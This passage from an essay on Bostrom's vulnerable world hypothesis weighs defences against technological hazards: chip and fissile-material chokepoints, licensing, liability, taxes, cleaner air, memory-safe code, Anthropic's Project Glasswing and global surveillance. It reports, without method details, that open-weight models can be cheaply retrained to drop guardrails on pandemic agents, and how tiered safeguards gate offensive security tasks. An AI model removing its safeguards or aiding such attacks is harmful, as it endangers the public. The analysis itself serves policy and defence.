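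At that doubling time, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270. Suppose testers want 100 tasks as long as the horizon, and pay five skilled people $100 an hour to attempt each one. The human comparison would cost $1.35 million at 27 hours per task and $13.5 million at 270. A person would take almost seven working weeks to finish one of the longer tasks, and in that time the horizon would grow by about a third.

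AI already does some of this work. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, more than any group of people could have read. But when METR asked models to design new tests, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI currently seems much better at searching for a known kind of problem than at deciding what to search for. Given how fast models are improving, that could change within a year or two.

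### Are unrestricted models easier to build?

Nielsen argues that it is "intrinsically far easier to build unrestricted systems than aligned ones". An aligned system, in his sense, has guardrails that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. He reasons that understanding reality is a simple, well-defined goal that can be checked against the world, while guardrails are complex and people disagree about where to put them. He adds that developers can easily reuse the techniques for building safe models to build less safe ones.

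The biologist Kevin Esvelt's best evidence concerns models whose weights anyone can download. He found that someone could retrain such a model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. His study compared the altered model with the original but not with an ordinary web search, so it is clearer evidence of how cheaply guardrails can be removed than of how much danger results.

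The claim that hazards are easier to create than to prevent is less convincing for models built from scratch, because most of the computation is needed with or without guardrails. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% as much computation as its original training. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to provide the part of alignment that customers want. They have less reason to train models to refuse dangerous requests, because the people making those requests are also customers.

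Disagreement about guardrails also matters less for the worst requests than Nielsen suggests, because almost nobody thinks a chatbot should help a cult start a pandemic. The difficult cases are dual-use questions, which look much the same whoever asks them.

Still, part of his argument fits the recent evidence. Training has improved models fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. There is no comparable test for whether a model is honest or will behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Making a model more capable is therefore probably easier than establishing that it is safe, even though basic alignment training takes few resources.

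Published research gives another rough measure of the imbalance. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* counted the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. Security venues published more than twice as many of the attack papers as of the defence papers, while several leading AI conferences published slightly more on defence. These counts are weak evidence that attacking AI is easier than defending it, because an overview of one type of attack cites more attacks, companies often keep their defences secret, and one good defence can be worth more than many attacks.

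Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes inspection practical. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for staff of Transluce, an independent research organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks. They would check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Outsiders don't normally have such access, and the 2025 audits suggest it matters. But the arrangement is short, voluntary and limited to one company.

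Inspection is most useful while the developer still controls the model. If Transluce or anyone else finds a fault in a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI can retrain it, and every customer gets the corrected version without installing anything. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

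## Ways to make prevention easier than creation

As with an AI model that only its developer controls, prevention gets easier wherever everyone who could create a hazard depends on something scarce.

### Watching a scarce input

A chokepoint lets governments watch a material or a supplier, so they don't have to work out who is dangerous. Fissile material is the clearest example. A bomb takes several kilograms of it, and inspectors can audit it much like cash. They add what a plant received to what it had at the start of the year, subtract what it sent out, and compare the result with what is there now. If some is missing, somebody either measured wrongly or took it.

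Measurement error limits this method, especially at big plants. If inspectors can measure the material to within 1%, they could miss the loss of one kilogram at a plant that handles 100 kilograms a year, but that is too little for a bomb. At a plant that handles 10 tonnes a year, they could miss 100 kilograms, so they would need other checks, such as cameras and seals. The method also covers only the plants that inspectors know about.

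New technology can weaken a chokepoint. Bostrom advises against research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes a bomb easier to build. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this. But a ban would restrain power companies, which obey the law, more than a government that wants a bomb. And there is no chokepoint to control if the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and metal in his "easy nukes" scenario.

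Specialised chips could be a chokepoint for AI, since training a leading model takes a great many of them. In one way they are easier to track than plutonium, because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. Unlike plutonium, though, a finished model can be copied freely by anyone who steals or downloads it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Inspectors who find a chip must also learn what it is computing.

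The threshold would also have to keep falling. If the number of chips needed for a given dangerous ability fell tenfold a year, a rule that covered anyone with 100,000 chips would have to cover anyone with 1,000 two years later. Counting chips would therefore probably delay the spread of a new ability by a few years at most, which helps only if defenders use that time.

Skilled people can also be a temporary chokepoint. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need special equipment and expertise, so screening applicants to a few kinds of laboratory more closely could make a real difference. If one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, and specialists are like everyone else, a group of 10,000 specialists has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. But once 100 million people can use the technology, about 100 of them would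 be willing to misuse it.

### Licences, liability and taxes

Licensing requires developers to supply evidence of safety before they sell a product, much as REACH does for chemicals. Bostrom suggests licensing amateur genetic engineering. The main drawback is delay, and American reviews of new chemicals give a rough idea of how long it might be.

Between 2016 and 2025, EPA decided on 1,801 new chemicals, blocking 23 and restricting another 1,001. If each review took about 1.9 years, the average wait in 2024, the combined delay was roughly 150 years for each chemical blocked, but about 3.3 years for each chemical blocked or restricted. Counting the restrictions makes the reviews seem much less wasteful, at least if most restrictions prevent some harm.

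Delay can still cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose 100 new medical products each wait a year for a licence. One of them would have killed 1,000 people, and the review catches it. The other 99 would each have saved 20 lives during that year. The review then prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 1,980. If it took six months, it would prevent about as many deaths as it caused. Regulators also have a reason to be slow, because the public can see the victims of a bad approval but rarely hears about people whom a delayed product would have saved. Products that companies abandon are even harder to count.

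Liability avoids the delay by making companies pay for harm afterwards. It suits harms that build up slowly and that investigators can trace, such as pollution. Bostrom notes that in such cases it is tolerable if a few offenders escape. Liability doesn't suit disasters that cause more damage than the company responsible is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million, or 1% of the expected damage. Liability also doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die.

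A tax can make companies pay for risk in advance. In his notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen considers taxing AI companies for the harms their products cause, including harms from models whose weights they publish. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a tax set to match the damage an activity does to other people. It would give companies a reason to make their products safer without requiring permission to sell them.

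The tax rate is hard to set because someone has to put a price on a disaster that hasn't happened. Nielsen points out that the models posing this risk may also bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. He also expects harm from unfunded and perhaps anonymous groups, which would be hard to tax. A tax therefore seems most useful for known companies and fairly common harms, while a licence makes more sense for rare products that could do irreparable damage.

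### Defences that don't need to recognise the threat

All these controls require someone to decide which things are dangerous. Cleaning indoor air does not, because ventilation, filters and far-ultraviolet light reduce the number of airborne germs whether or not any laboratory has identified them.

Several modest measures can together end an outbreak, because an outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose that number is 2. If cleaner air prevented 40% of infections, the number would fall to 1.2, and the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly. Masks that prevented 40% would have the same effect. Both together would reduce the number to 0.72 (2 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the outbreak would die out.

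The 40% figures are illustrative, and real ones would vary with the germ, the building and how carefully people wore their masks. Filters in offices and schools don't protect people at home, and cleaner air does little against infections that spread through water or insect bites. Protective equipment also has to be on hand before an outbreak starts. Still, these measures would help against ordinary flu, so the money isn't wasted if no engineered pathogen ever appears.

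Memory-safe programming languages are the nearest equivalent in software, since they rule out a whole type of flaw without anyone having to find each instance. Anthropic's dashboard gives some idea of how much these languages could prevent. In early November 2026 it listed 95 published catalogue records for flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. Of these, 65 (68%) were labelled as flaws in which a program reads or writes outside the proper block of memory, or uses memory it has already released.

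That share is probably too high for software in general, because much of the list comes from older projects written in languages that don't prevent such mistakes. At least two of the 65 were in code written in Rust, which can still have such flaws where programmers switch off the usual checks. More importantly, attackers don't need memory flaws. They are known to have used two of the flaws credited to Anthropic, and a memory-safe language would have prevented neither. The Hacker News describes one as a way to slip commands into a website's database and the other as a way to forge a login session.

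Rewriting old code takes the most effort. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists this among the tasks its Claude Mythos Preview model can help with, so the effort required should fall. But a rewrite can introduce other kinds of mistakes, and people still have to install the new code.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to a model that the company did not plan to make generally available. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

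The early results showed why a head start could matter. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Developers had patched both flaws by the time of the announcement.

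Anthropic then widened access in stages.

- In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.
- In August it put Mythos 5 into a scanning service whose users never get direct access to the model. A person has to approve every patch, according to TNW (2026).
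- In October it let vetted security teams apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer restrictions at each level.

In a test described by The Hacker News, safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 security tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users with the defensive level, and none for users at the third level, who are authorised to stage attacks on systems they are testing. The model completed 34 of the tasks at that third level. A company can therefore control quite precisely what each group may do, but it still has to judge who belongs in which group. DNA companies have the same problem when they check a customer's intentions.

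Organisations outside the project benefited only if insiders passed on what they found. At first, partners had to keep their findings within the project. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic later let partners share them with regulators, maintainers and the public, and that large American banks shared findings with smaller ones. Even so, the roughly 200 partners were a tiny fraction of the "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" that Anthropic expected to need such tools. The organisations that most need help are often the least able to keep a powerful model secure, so a scheme that requires good security will tend to exclude them.

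The bigger problem was that defenders couldn't make full use of the time. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97 of them. By November 2, the patched share had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had patched about three flaws a day while about 21 new reports arrived each day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

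In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The head start may have been even shorter. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from attackers achieved little, although the project still got large companies to search their own code.

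More money for fixing would probably have made the head start more useful. Anthropic began with up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, so less than 4% of the total was cash for the people handling the results. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. TNW reports that the fund will support patching, automation and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits help if AI can do the patching, but they don't pay volunteers to review the patches.

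### Inventing the defence first

Early access gives defenders a lead of months. Some writers want a lead of years, which would require inventing defences before the hazards they protect against. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites a precedent from ancient China. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and also developed and taught ways to defend cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

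Differential technological development is the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Bostrom named the modern version in 2002, according to *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). He argues that the principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order in which technologies arrive still matters.

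Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, and that each year between the two carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is about 10%. If policy could delay the technology by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap would shrink to one year and the total risk to 2%.

The same arithmetic supports faster progress in general, but only if the yearly risk stays the same and people can put the defence to use just as quickly. If everything arrived twice as fast, the gap would shrink from five years to two and a half, and the risk would fall to about 5% without anyone having to choose between technologies. Glasswing's patching figures suggest that people often can't put defences to use that quickly. Faster research doesn't shorten a treaty negotiation or a hospital's wait for a night when it can switch its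 computers off.

It is often hard to tell in advance which technology is defensive. Bostrom considers some cases fairly obvious, and would avoid work on biological weapons and speed up ways of monitoring disease outbreaks. Many others are less obvious. The scientists who made mousepox more lethal wanted a contraceptive for mice, and Mythos Preview finds the same flaws whether its user means to fix them or exploit them. Nielsen's example is technologies for improving human intelligence, which some people hope would protect humanity against a rogue AI but which could also give dangerous people new abilities.

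Officials' mistakes matter more when they slow research down than when they speed it up. Suppose 1% of research directions are seriously dangerous and officials judge each direction correctly 90% of the time. They would hold back 11 harmless directions for every dangerous one, and some of those might have led to defences. If they instead funded extra research that looked defensive, most of their mistakes would waste money but do little other harm. The principle of favouring defensive research over dangerous research is therefore easier to defend as a guide to funding than as a reason for bans, except in clear cases such as biological weapons.

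Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a similar approach called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. Nielsen sees considerable overlap between d/acc and Bostrom's principle, but says Buterin puts more emphasis on making defence profitable. Nielsen thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to do this. Much of safety is a public good, which markets undersupply.

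Suppose a café could spend €1,000 a year on air filters that prevent €3,000 worth of illness. Only €300 of the benefit goes to the café, through fewer sick days among its staff. The rest goes to its customers and everyone they would have infected. The owner would lose €700 by installing the filters, although society would gain €2,000. A subsidy of just over €700 would change the owner's decision, as would a rule requiring filters in every café.

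A government can pay for a defence without predicting every future threat. The same reasoning supports paying people to maintain open-source software. Nielsen calls his version of this approach "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with new capabilities, including kinds of safety that the market won't supply or may even oppose. Deciding how much defence to buy is still difficult because nobody can measure the disasters it will prevent.

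### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom doubts that these remedies would be enough against the worst technologies he can imagine. If one person could destroy a city with common materials, a chokepoint would be impossible, and delaying the invention would only postpone the disaster. He concludes that for a general solution, states would have to be able to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. Some form of global governance would also have to make every state do this and keep states from using such weapons themselves.

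Bostrom's best-known illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI looks for suspicious activity and passes it to human "freedom officers", who can speak to the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate images, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that, at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

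He presents this as a way of thinking about extreme dangers and doesn't give an overall verdict on whether the world should build it. He says that the less likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, the weaker the reason to build it. His argument also covers only acts that nearly everyone opposes, so it wouldn't justify using the tags against dissidents or petty criminals.

Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. If it stopped 99.9% of the roughly 8,000 people whom no punishment would deter, eight would remain, and for some technologies one would be enough to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to raise few false alarms. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio while catching all 8,000, the system could wrongly identify at most 800,000 people,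 or one in 10,000 people worldwide.

Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work. Bostrom warns that an easy method of causing harm could be used within hours or days of its discovery, while a surveillance system would take years to build. International agreement is also slow. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of most of their weapons, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused.

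The strongest objection is that this would create a new hazard. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion and make people afraid to hold unpopular opinions. If the wrong group captured a world government, nobody outside it could show that there was a better way to live. The danger would last as long as the system did, and even a 0.2% annual chance of capture would add up to about 18% over a century. Keeping the system on standby doesn't remove this danger, since whoever takes power can switch it on.

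A world government could itself cause a catastrophe. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population while they controlled the country in the 1970s. A world government that caused the deaths of the same share of the world's population would exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilisation. To enforce his rules everywhere, the government would also need dangerous tools. Bostrom mentions that it might keep nuclear weapons in case a state broke the ban and built its own, and its surveillance would depend on an AI that watched everyone on Earth.

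A powerful government also might not use its power to prevent disasters. Governments have often failed to solve problems entirely within their control, as Britain did with asbestos. The case for a world government is therefore much weaker than the case for solving the problems it is supposed to solve. A world government would be a reasonable choice only if a technology like "easy nukes" were close and no more limited measure could stop it.

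Nielsen shares much of this unease but thinks people should try to imagine better kinds of surveillance. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet Apple has apparently done him little harm. He wonders whether careful design could produce "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much freedom as they have now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

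Apple is only partly a reassuring example, because it has no police force and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen argues more convincingly that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, so their designers have left many obvious improvements untried. On a small scale, SecureDNA's encrypted screening already looks for dangerous sequences without revealing the rest of a customer's order. But it relies on a list of known sequences, and nobody has a comparable list of dangerous physical actions.
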